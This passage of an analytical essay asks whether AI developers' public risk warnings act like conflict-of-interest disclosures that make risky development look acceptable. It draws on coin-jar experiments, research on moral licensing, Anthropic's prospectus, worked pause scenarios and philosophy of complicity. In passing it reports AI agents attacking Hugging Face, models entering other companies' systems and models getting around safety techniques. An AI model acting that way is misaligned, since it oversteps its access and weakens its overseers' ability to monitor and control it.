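The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each one an adviser or an estimator. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser then wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

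An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing for a guess more than $5 out. The advisers' pay depended on their group:

- With shared interests, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, on the same scale, and a note told the estimator so.
- With a hidden conflict, advisers earned more the further the estimator overshot. They got $1 if the guess was 50 cents to $1 too high, rising to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. Nobody told the estimators.
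- With a disclosed conflict, the pay was the same, but a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator about it.

Advisers also recorded their private estimate of each jar's value, with a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. Everyone received a fixed $7.50 plus their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports the results. The jars held $18.16 on average.

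| Average | Shared interests | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

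Disclosing advisers' conflicts more than doubled their exaggeration, from $3.32 above what they privately believed to $7.10. Estimators who read the disclosure became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the higher advice. Disclosure raised the advice by $4, while the gap between the advice and the guesses grew by only about $2.50, an increase that could have been due to chance. The estimators' errors rose significantly, and the fall in their pay narrowly missed statistical significance.

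The experiment had a flaw, because students tended to undervalue the jars. Inflated advice therefore sometimes moved a guess closer to the true value, and an estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further away.

The same researchers addressed this in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and the advisers had to handwrite the disclosure. Advice averaged about $204,000 when advisers and estimators shared interests, $236,137 when advisers had a hidden conflict of interest, and $255,394 when they disclosed the conflict. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but Cain reports similar effects on pay.

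There are two likely reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect. They may also feel that listeners who have been warned can look after themselves, which psychologists call moral licensing. The coin game could not separate these explanations. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested each in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice.

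An AI company might exaggerate by overselling its safety measures to a public alarmed by its warnings. Licensing might mean starting a riskier training run because everybody knows the dangers. Outside evaluators could help with exaggeration by giving people something to compare the company's claims with.

### When disclosure works better

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three later experiments that found conditions in which disclosure helps. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how good the advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, as did Sah when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first.

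Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so advice outside that range was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, advisers who gave bad advice were certain to lose money if the listener chose to punish them. By contrast, a doctor with a financial interest in a drug may sincerely believe it is the best treatment, and a patient who does badly on it cannot easily tell whether the advice was biased.

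Reputation may not be a complete remedy either. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to worry about their reputations. It concludes that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that requiring disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Claims about catastrophic AI risk are hard to check. If a developer calls its risk low and a year passes without a catastrophe, the developer may have been right, or it may have been wrong but lucky. Disclosure should work better for narrower claims, because they are easier to check. For example, if a company says its agents cannot reach the internet and one does, everybody can see that the claim was false.

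### Whether a good deed frees people to do wrong

Moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people feel freer to do something bad, is not limited to disclosure. In a study by Monin and Miller, people who had first shown they were not prejudiced were more likely to act on racist or sexist stereotypes. If licensing is common, developers who have warned the world about AI might feel they have earned some freedom to build it.

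The evidence for moral licensing has weakened. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, 2014) reports repeats of experiments in which people who wrote about their own good qualities became less generous or less cooperative. None of the three attempts, including one with 940 participants, reproduced the effect.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. That estimate was probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this bias and got estimates between roughly zero and 0.18, depending on the method.

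In a more recent analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined 111 experiments and found an overall effect of 0.18. The effect was 0.61 when somebody had watched the good deed and 0.14 when nobody had. They conclude that licensing has more to do with reputation than with a private feeling of having earned credit. A chief executive's published essay is highly visible, so the overall average may understate any licensing effect it has.

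### From students to companies

These experiments differ greatly from the situation of an AI company. The advisers in the coin game had to disclose their pay, whereas developers mostly choose to warn, and they warn about a danger rather than their own finances. A student decides alone within minutes, while a company decides over months and involves people who may disagree. The people who write the company's warnings may also not be the ones who plan its training runs.

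*License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) examined 49 large American firms and found that those with better records of social responsibility later behaved more irresponsibly. The link was stronger in firms whose chief executive made a public display of being moral. This is suggestive, but the sample was small, and the study could not show that the good conduct caused the bad. Big firms with many projects may do more of both.

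A public warning can also restrain a company, because employees, journalists and regulators can hold the company to it. Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November. Anthropic might have done so anyway, but it became more cautious after the warning, the opposite of what licensing predicts.

Some evidence suggests that candour wins trust. Cain cites research in which managers who volunteered bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least for a while. He also cites a finding that patients readily accept that gifts can influence doctors but rarely think their own doctor is affected.

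The AI warnings have drawn a less favorable reaction. After Amodei's September essay, Fight for the Future agreed that the technology was dangerous and demanded strict regulation in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), but its director said that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say". A digital rights group is not typical of the public, but its response shows that a warning can raise concern without raising trust in the person who gives it.

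### When disclosure replaces restriction

The argument that warnings make risky development look acceptable is strongest where institutions are involved. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Cain and Banker think the simplest harm may be the most consequential, which is that people rely on disclosure instead of trying to remove the conflict. Cain quotes the journalist James Surowiecki, who suggested that Wall Street liked full disclosure because "it requires no substantive change".

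The history of auditing partly supports the idea that public warnings make risky practices look acceptable. In 2000, American regulators worried that accounting firms were auditing companies that also paid them for consulting, so they made the firms disclose how much each client paid and for what. Enron went bankrupt the following year, after its auditor had failed to correct or expose hundreds of millions of dollars in overstated profits. Later interventions led accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting. The disclosure rule may have delayed that separation, but without it, regulators might have done nothing in 2000.

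New York's RAISE Act is a more direct example from AI. Disclosure requirements replaced a ban on dangerous releases, though the governor's reasons may have had little to do with the companies' warnings. Amodei, one of the people giving those warnings, has not used them to defend this change, and has since argued that disclosure rules are no longer enough.

### What developers said and what they did next

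In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic released its next main model, Claude 2, six weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo that November. Anthropic's original pledge to pause came between those two releases.

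In June 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. They worried that AI systems might soon design their own successors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reported that they wanted leading companies to be able to verify that rivals had slowed down and were not racing ahead in secret. The institute promised to study the problem and "take actions" but did not specify any. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments should make such decisions.

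Clark told CNN that the industry needed a brake. "All I have is a gas pedal," he said (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*). The industry had no shared way to stop, but Anthropic had a brake of its own and used it that summer. Three days before the call for a brake, Anthropic (2026) had announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to sell shares to the public.

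Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, since current models, unlike those of 2023, were capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails.

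Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to what its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

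Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after the essay. Its shares began trading ten days later, after an offering that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported that it raised about $119.5 billion in total from the public offering and a private sale to Google, Nvidia and other business partners.

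### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, was a different kind of warning because securities law penalises companies that mislead investors. Before the filing, the website The State of AI had pointed out that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences until it had to put its views in a document that its officers and directors sign.

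*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline. A catastrophe might be more than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole industry, could cover.

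The length of a company's list of risks proves little by itself. Companies going public commonly list many risks, as a finance professor told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026). A company that has mentioned a danger is also harder to sue for hiding it. Investors who dislike the risks in Anthropic's filing can decline to buy the shares, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing offers little to everyone else who bears the risk.

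In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He contrasts this with Amodei's statement six weeks earlier that the process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The two positions are compatible if Anthropic intends to be very careful, but the public heard mostly about the danger of a process that investors were told the business depends on.

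### Salesmanship, advantage and sincerity

Some critics think the warnings are marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction also advertises how powerful the technology is. But if Anthropic were using extinction to sell itself, its prospectus would be a natural place to dwell on it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly there, played the danger down, and tried to sound like a normal company.

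The warnings have also drawn plenty of mockery. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) includes a spoof prospectus in which the collapse of civilisation is "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission".

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defends the warnings more broadly. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. A few months before he co-founded OpenAI, for example, Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

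This is good evidence that the leaders mean what they say, but sincere warnings could still make risky development look acceptable. The advisers in the coin game disclosed their conflicts of interest truthfully, and the estimators still ended up worse off.

Other critics suspect that developers want rules that only they can afford to follow. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls the word "frontier" a moat, and notes that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all agreed with Amodei within hours. Such quick agreement could come from either a shared commercial interest or a shared fear, so the details of the proposed rules are better evidence. Anthropic has asked for regulation that would bind it too, which counts against the charge, but its leaked bill would have made it very hard for the government to block a release.

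Lennard (2026) complains in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that apocalyptic talk draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. That is a fair criticism of how newspapers divide their space, but it gives no reason to think that the larger danger is unreal or that developers should keep quiet about it.

The hardest complaint to answer is that the people giving the warnings lead the companies developing the technology. When Altman wrote in November that AI was progressing too fast, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarked, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar point about Amodei, whose company was winning the race he deplored. Karpf added in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*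 (2026), that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share offering. Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators are comparable to bank supervisors, who are backed by serious government penalties.

Both companies can reply that they did act. As Landymore acknowledges, OpenAI had paused training in September and Anthropic had just delayed its next run. The warnings also gave voters and legislators information that only the developers had, including how quickly AI was speeding up its own development. These actions were useful, but the companies could still sell shares and release new models in the same months.

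### A test for warnings

Readers can judge a developer's warning by asking whether the developer names its own product, says what would make it stop, gives something up by issuing the warning, and changes its behavior as a result. The table applies these questions to the 2023 statement and Amodei's September essay.

| Question | Extinction-risk statement (2023) | September essay (2026) |
|---|---|---|
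| Does it name the speaker's own product? | No, only AI in general | Partly. It admits to incidents at Anthropic, but its main example is OpenAI's |
| Does it say what would make the speaker stop? | No | No. None of its three steps names a result that would stop Anthropic |
| Did it cost the speaker something? | Very little | Something. Outsiders can now see and report on Anthropic's work |
| Did it change what the speaker did? | Not visibly | Partly. Evaluators moved in, and a delay followed in November |

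The 2023 statement meets none of these criteria, and signing it gave nobody a reason to think better of the signatory's next model. The statement may still have been true, and it helped make extinction a respectable subject for governments to discuss.

The essay does better, mainly because Anthropic took its first step without waiting for anyone else. Its weakest point is that it gives no condition for stopping, so readers cannot tell whether the next alarming incident will lead to a halt or another warning.

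The last question matters most because a company can name its product in a warning and make a small sacrifice while carrying on much as before. The size of the change matters too. Amodei acknowledged in November that Anthropic's new 14-day wait was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for.

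## The reasons developers give for not halting

The main reason developers give for slowing down so little by themselves is that their rivals would carry on without them.

If Anthropic stopped, its customers would move to competitors, and many of its researchers would probably follow. Equally capable models would still arrive, perhaps a few months later, from companies that might be less careful. Anthropic would have no frontier model of its own to study and less influence over industry norms. If all this is right, halting alone would ruin a careful developer without protecting anyone.

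Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* calls for an option to pause, but argues that a lone pause "accomplishes much less" than a joint one. A company could pause alone immediately, but this would change which company leads without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. The essay also warns that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up.

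OpenAI similarly argued on 30 November that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin reported that OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

In his November essay, Amodei added that a careful company does good by staying near the front, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies soon become more interested in it. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

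This is in tension with the argument from rivals. If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices, they might copy its halts too. Amodei could answer that competitors give up little by copying a safety technique and a lot by copying a halt, which is probably right. But then short halts should spread more easily than long ones, so the argument from rivals is weaker against short halts.

### When a lone halt lowers the risk

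In the earlier example of a system that might kill a million people, the developer had no rivals. The risk of disaster was 1.9% if it continued with a warning and 0.5% if it halted. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer has competitors. If it halts, the risk is still 0.5% if they halt too, but rises to 2.25% if they don't, because a less careful company takes the lead.

Let q be the chance that the rivals follow. Then:

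risk after a halt = q × 0.5% + (1 − q) × 2.25% = 2.25% − q × 1.75%

This is below 1.9% only if q is more than 0.35 ÷ 1.75, or 20%. The threshold moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk if rivals follow | Risk if they do not | A halt lowers the risk if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5% | 2.25% | 20% |
| Rivals are only slightly less careful | 0.5% | 1.95% | 3% |
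| Rivals are far less careful | 0.5% | 3% | 44% |
| A joint halt is too short to fix much | 1.5% | 2.25% | 47% |
| Much of the danger comes from the developer's own model | 0.5% | 1.7% | No minimum |

In the last row, the halt helps even if no other developer halts. This is the natural assumption when every training run is a separate chance of disaster. If two developers pose equal risks and one stops, the halt makes things worse only if the other becomes almost twice as dangerous.

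If one developer halts, the race among the others might become less dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race and finds that extra competitors can increase the danger, since each team skimps on safety to finish first. A developer that drops out reduces that pressure somewhat, though a rival that inherits its customers and staff may speed up.

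The argument from rivals is stronger if the main danger comes from whichever company first reaches some level of capability, because a careful leader then keeps a careless company from getting there first. But the careless company still gets there second, so a head start protects people only if the leader can use it to strengthen the public's defences or get binding rules in place before the next developer catches up.

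Passing the threshold doesn't mean the developer must halt, because it may also count its own losses. If q is 30%, halting lowers the risk from 1.9% to 1.725% and saves an expected 1,750 lives. A bystander allowed to give its own losses ten times the weight could refuse if the extra cost exceeded $1.75 billion. A developer that created the danger may favor itself less. At twice the weight, it could refuse only if the extra cost exceeded $8.75 billion.

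The example also treats a halt as permanent. Suppose instead that the developer pauses for six weeks and resumes if nobody joins it. In that case it falls slightly behind its rivals, and the final risk is, say, 1.92% rather than 2.25%. A trial pause lowers the risk if q is above 0.02 ÷ 1.42, or about 1.4%. Rivals who expect the developer to resume have less reason to join, so q might be lower than for an open-ended halt. Even so, someone who rejects a trial pause on these numbers must believe there is almost no chance of anyone joining.

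### How much time a lone halt buys

If the leading developer halts alone, the next one eventually reaches the same capabilities. The halt therefore delays those capabilities by its own length or by the size of the lead, whichever is shorter. With a two-month lead, a six-week pause delays them by six weeks. A one-year pause delays them by only two months, and another developer leads for the remaining ten.

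American frontier companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months, and Amodei adds, in the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Amodei uses these figures to show that a six-week delay is substantial, so he has some reason to make the leads look short. The gap in the one ability that matters for a particular danger can also be much larger than the overall lead.

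The lead over Chinese developers matters especially because some of them publish their models' weights, which nobody can take back. If every American company withheld a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers, Amodei's estimate implies that a comparable Chinese model, perhaps one that anyone could download, would probably exist within a year. That would give hospitals and software companies useful time to fix their systems, but it would not be long enough to build an international treaty. If a developer in second or third place halted alone, it would remove the risk from its own models but would not delay the frontier.

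The estimates assume that followers keep their present speed. Some of that speed comes from the leader's releases, which show them what is possible and give them outputs to learn from. If the leader stops, followers may slow down somewhat too, so they could take longer to catch up than the current lead implies.

A proposal posted in June on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026) is aimed at this mechanism. The company with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could have access to it. The proposal claims that the frontier then could not advance, by definition, although it could if a competitor used the model to build something better. The arrangement would still stop the leader from compounding its lead and reduce the imbalance of power between it and everyone else. Its author does not want to slow down AI's self-improvement, and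 was describing what a company that calls for a slowdown ought to do. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research is a very mild version of the same idea.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Besides making a claim about consequences, developers who appeal to their rivals may mean that a company does nothing wrong by building what others would have built anyway. The case of the torturer Franz, whose colleague would have taken his place, shows how hard that is to accept.

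The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each steals one villager's bowl of beans. The next week the bandits are troubled by what they did, so each takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover concluded that people must count small shares of a harm as real harms, because otherwise the bandits would have done nothing wrong in the second raid.

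This answers a developer who says that its models add only slightly to the danger, but not one who says that somebody else would do the same harm if it stopped. Glover was sympathetic to judging such cases by their results. He doubted what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. A scientist who refuses to work on a weapon and sees a keener colleague take the job may have protected only his own conscience. But Glover stressed that refusing also has side effects. It can encourage other people to refuse, while giving in makes it easier for the next person to use the same excuse.

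Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made the outcome worse, since the man would have died anyway, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The relevant acts are those of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

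Under Parfit's rule, AI developers cannot each excuse themselves by pointing to the others. If three companies are each building a system that will cause a disaster, and one system is enough, the three together cause it. But the rule does not apply well where halting would make the disaster more likely. Unlike the second gunman, who does not protect the victim by shooting, a developer that lowers the risk from 2.25% to 1.9% by staying in the race does protect people. It has a defence if it can show that staying in lowers the risk.

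In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz starts from the bombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part and hardly any of them individually affected how much of the city burned. He argues that each is still accountable because he intended to do his share of something they were doing together. Engineers and executives at one company easily meet that condition. Competing companies mostly don't, since each would be happy to see the others fail, and Kutz treats harms from uncoordinated conduct as a harder problem. His principle therefore applies better to an employee who thinks the project would continue without her than to a company that thinks its industry would continue without it.

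None of the three philosophers excuses a developer merely because another would take its place. A developer can still argue that its own presence makes people safer, but that is a factual claim, and the developer has to support it.

### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

The rivals that American developers mention most are in China, which makes the argument about countries as well as companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Leonard Dung, rejects the view that a powerful country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) before its competitors do.

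The paper argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, partly because it leaves too little time for safety research and could destabilise relations between nuclear powers. It also argues that winning may bring less than supporters of racing expect, since a lead in AI might not let one country dominate the rest, and that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk.

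Supporters of racing dispute the last claim most. They argue that if the other side will not cooperate or would cheat, the choice is between leading and following. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a large lead is a safety measure, because a country that is well ahead can give up part of its lead to get safety right.

Supporters of that reply should accept that a lead meant for safety must at some point be used for it. A company that cites its lead as a reason to continue, and then cites the risk of losing it as a reason not to pause, has given up this defence. Anthropic's six-week delay does use some of the lead, and if American companies are at least six months ahead of Chinese ones, they could all take several delays of that length before falling behind.

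### Whether halts spread

Biologists have twice halted their own research over its dangers. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of gene-splicing experiment until they understood the hazards better. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the agreement into guidelines the following year.

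The other halt came in January 2012, after two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Thirty-nine influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they extended to a year. When they ended it, scientists in the United States or with American funding still had to wait for the government's new rules.

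Both pauses show that people competing with each other, in this case for discoveries and prizes, can stop for longer than six weeks. But most of the field's leaders stopped together, so these halts were coordinated from the start. Berg came closer to halting alone when he postponed his own experiment, almost three years before the letter asked everyone else to stop. The biologists also had advantages that AI companies lack. They were giving up a narrow set of experiments, not their main product, and a few public bodies that funded the work could enforce the agreement.

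The day after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had partially paused because its models had entered other companies' systems. The two companies stopped at about the same time because they had similar problems, not because one followed the other's example.

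The halts did lead to talks. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Oreskovic (2026) reported Altman's suggestion that a coordinated plan might come soon and that the industry should put egos and competition aside. Three days later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three companies were working together on safety measures. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described plans for a standards body, without government oversight, that they hoped to launch by early 2027. In October, after Altman had presented three pacing proposals to employees, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

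Anthropic wanted other companies to match its November delay (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Altman and Brockman published their essay on the same day, but Constantin's account of it mentions no matching delay.

Developers who are behind may be the hardest to persuade, because they can catch up while the leader is halted. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, argues that those who are behind will never catch up if they slow down, and that international standards and audits would fix the leaders' position in law. It urges China to keep its own pace and treat alignment as a capability to develop rather than a brake. This is only one commentary, so it can't show what Chinese developers would do.

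This is too little evidence to say whether q is above 20% for a long halt, but it suggests that the chance depends on how a developer halts. Rivals are more likely to join if the developer shows them the test results that worried it, tells them what would end the halt, and stops something they could also stop without ruining themselves.

### Promising to stop if others do

A developer can also promise to halt on condition that its rivals do the same. Anthropic came close to making this promise in June. It wrote that if developers had reliable ways to check on each other, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* pointed out that this is not a pledge to pause alone.

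A conditional promise falls between a warning and a halt. It lets the dangerous work continue, as a warning does, but commits the developer to act if the condition is met.

In the worked example, promising to halt if rivals do has a clear advantage over halting alone, because the developer never ends up as the only one to stop. The risk is 0.5% if the rivals accept and stays at 1.9% if they refuse. With a 15% chance of acceptance, the average risk is 0.15 × 0.5% + 0.85 × 1.9% = 1.69%, compared with 1.99% for a lone halt with the same chance of being followed. But rivals may take an actual halt more seriously than a promise, and the halt does better if it raises the chance that they follow above 32%.

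If two companies each promise to stop once the other does, each can continue forever without breaking its promise. They need something to start the halt, such as a date, a test result or an announcement by a body they both trust. One solution is a pledge that takes effect for all signatories once enough companies have signed.

Anthropic recognises much of this. In its essay, it says a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, an agreed way to end it, and someone to settle disputes, but it doesn't propose candidates for any of the three. It adds that well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. It says checking would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips and power they need have many other uses, and a company that secretly carries on could take the lead. Countries have built ways to verify arms treaties,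 but doing so took decades.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November supplies a missing measure of capability. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A shared number is easier to negotiate over than a general impression of danger. But perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at dangerous tasks without improving its predictions of text. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

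A developer that wants its conditional promise to count for more than a warning can fill in these gaps on its own. It can name the rivals whose agreement it needs, the evidence it would accept, and the work it would stop, and it can be the first to let outsiders inspect its computers. If it does none of this, the condition may never be met, and the developer gives up nothing by making the promise.

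### The benefits that a halt would delay

Amodei began his career as a biologist and writes that he joined the field because he thought AI would become the best way to find treatments for major diseases. OpenAI's essay lists scientific discovery, new businesses, medical treatments and national security, and adds that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. If a halt delays a cure by a year, the people who die in that year never benefit from it, so promising that the benefits will come eventually isn't an adequate answer.

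How much a halt delays the benefits of AI depends on what is halted. If a developer postpones its next model, people can still use the existing ones. Anthropic itself expects major changes even if capabilities stayed at their present level, because most of the economy has barely begun to use existing AI. Clinical trials take years regardless of how fast a model can suggest drugs.

People who want a slowdown often want less than their opponents suppose. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a signatory of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". The benefits lost would be those of even faster progress.

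Developers also choose which benefits to pursue. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company could make its models better at mathematics with more effort but prioritizes automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, would prefer models better at medical research and worse at improving themselves, and blames competition for pushing developers the other way. A company that cites medicine as its reason for continuing could halt its work on self-improvement and continue its medical work.

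The benefits argument is therefore a strong reason not to withdraw useful models or stop all AI research for years, but a weak reason to reject a six-week delay. If safety work done during a pause would remove a large share of the risk, the same concern for lives supports pausing.

### AI as a defence against AI

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best available ones to secure critical systems. He expects that people will later need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents as they act and to invent protections against dangers such as engineered pathogens.

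But he immediately adds, "We must not let that become an excuse for recklessness," and he finds racing ahead at all costs absurd given the stakes. He also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

Huxiu's commentary calls this position unstable because someone who argues both that his own company must be fastest and that everybody should slow down will in practice achieve only the first. This overstates the case, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training, but it identifies the danger well. Every developer can describe its next model as a defence against the others' models, and each new model gives the others a reason to hurry.

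The argument is also weaker for training than for deployment, because securing systems now depends on using existing models well. In its first weeks, a project using Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws, and according to Anthropic, the bottleneck in cyber defence moved from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough. Training a model that is better at finding flaws doesn't relieve that bottleneck, and if attackers steal the model, they can use it to find flaws that nobody has had time to fix. Defenders may benefit more from a pause that gives them time to install fixes.

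The need for defence rules out some halts. If less careful developers could match today's best AI hacking abilities within a year, a developer that withheld those abilities from hospitals and software firms for that long would leave them exposed to attack. This supports giving defenders early access while delaying general release. A careful developer that stopped for several years while others continued might also have no model strong enough to help defend against much more capable attackers. A short halt on training the next model, with existing models still used for defence, avoids both problems.

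### Safety research that needs strong models

Researchers cannot study the failures of a model that nobody has built. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress on capability, and gives two examples. Training from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape a model's behaviour, was essential to the first AI assistants. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, became possible only once companies built models that reason this way.

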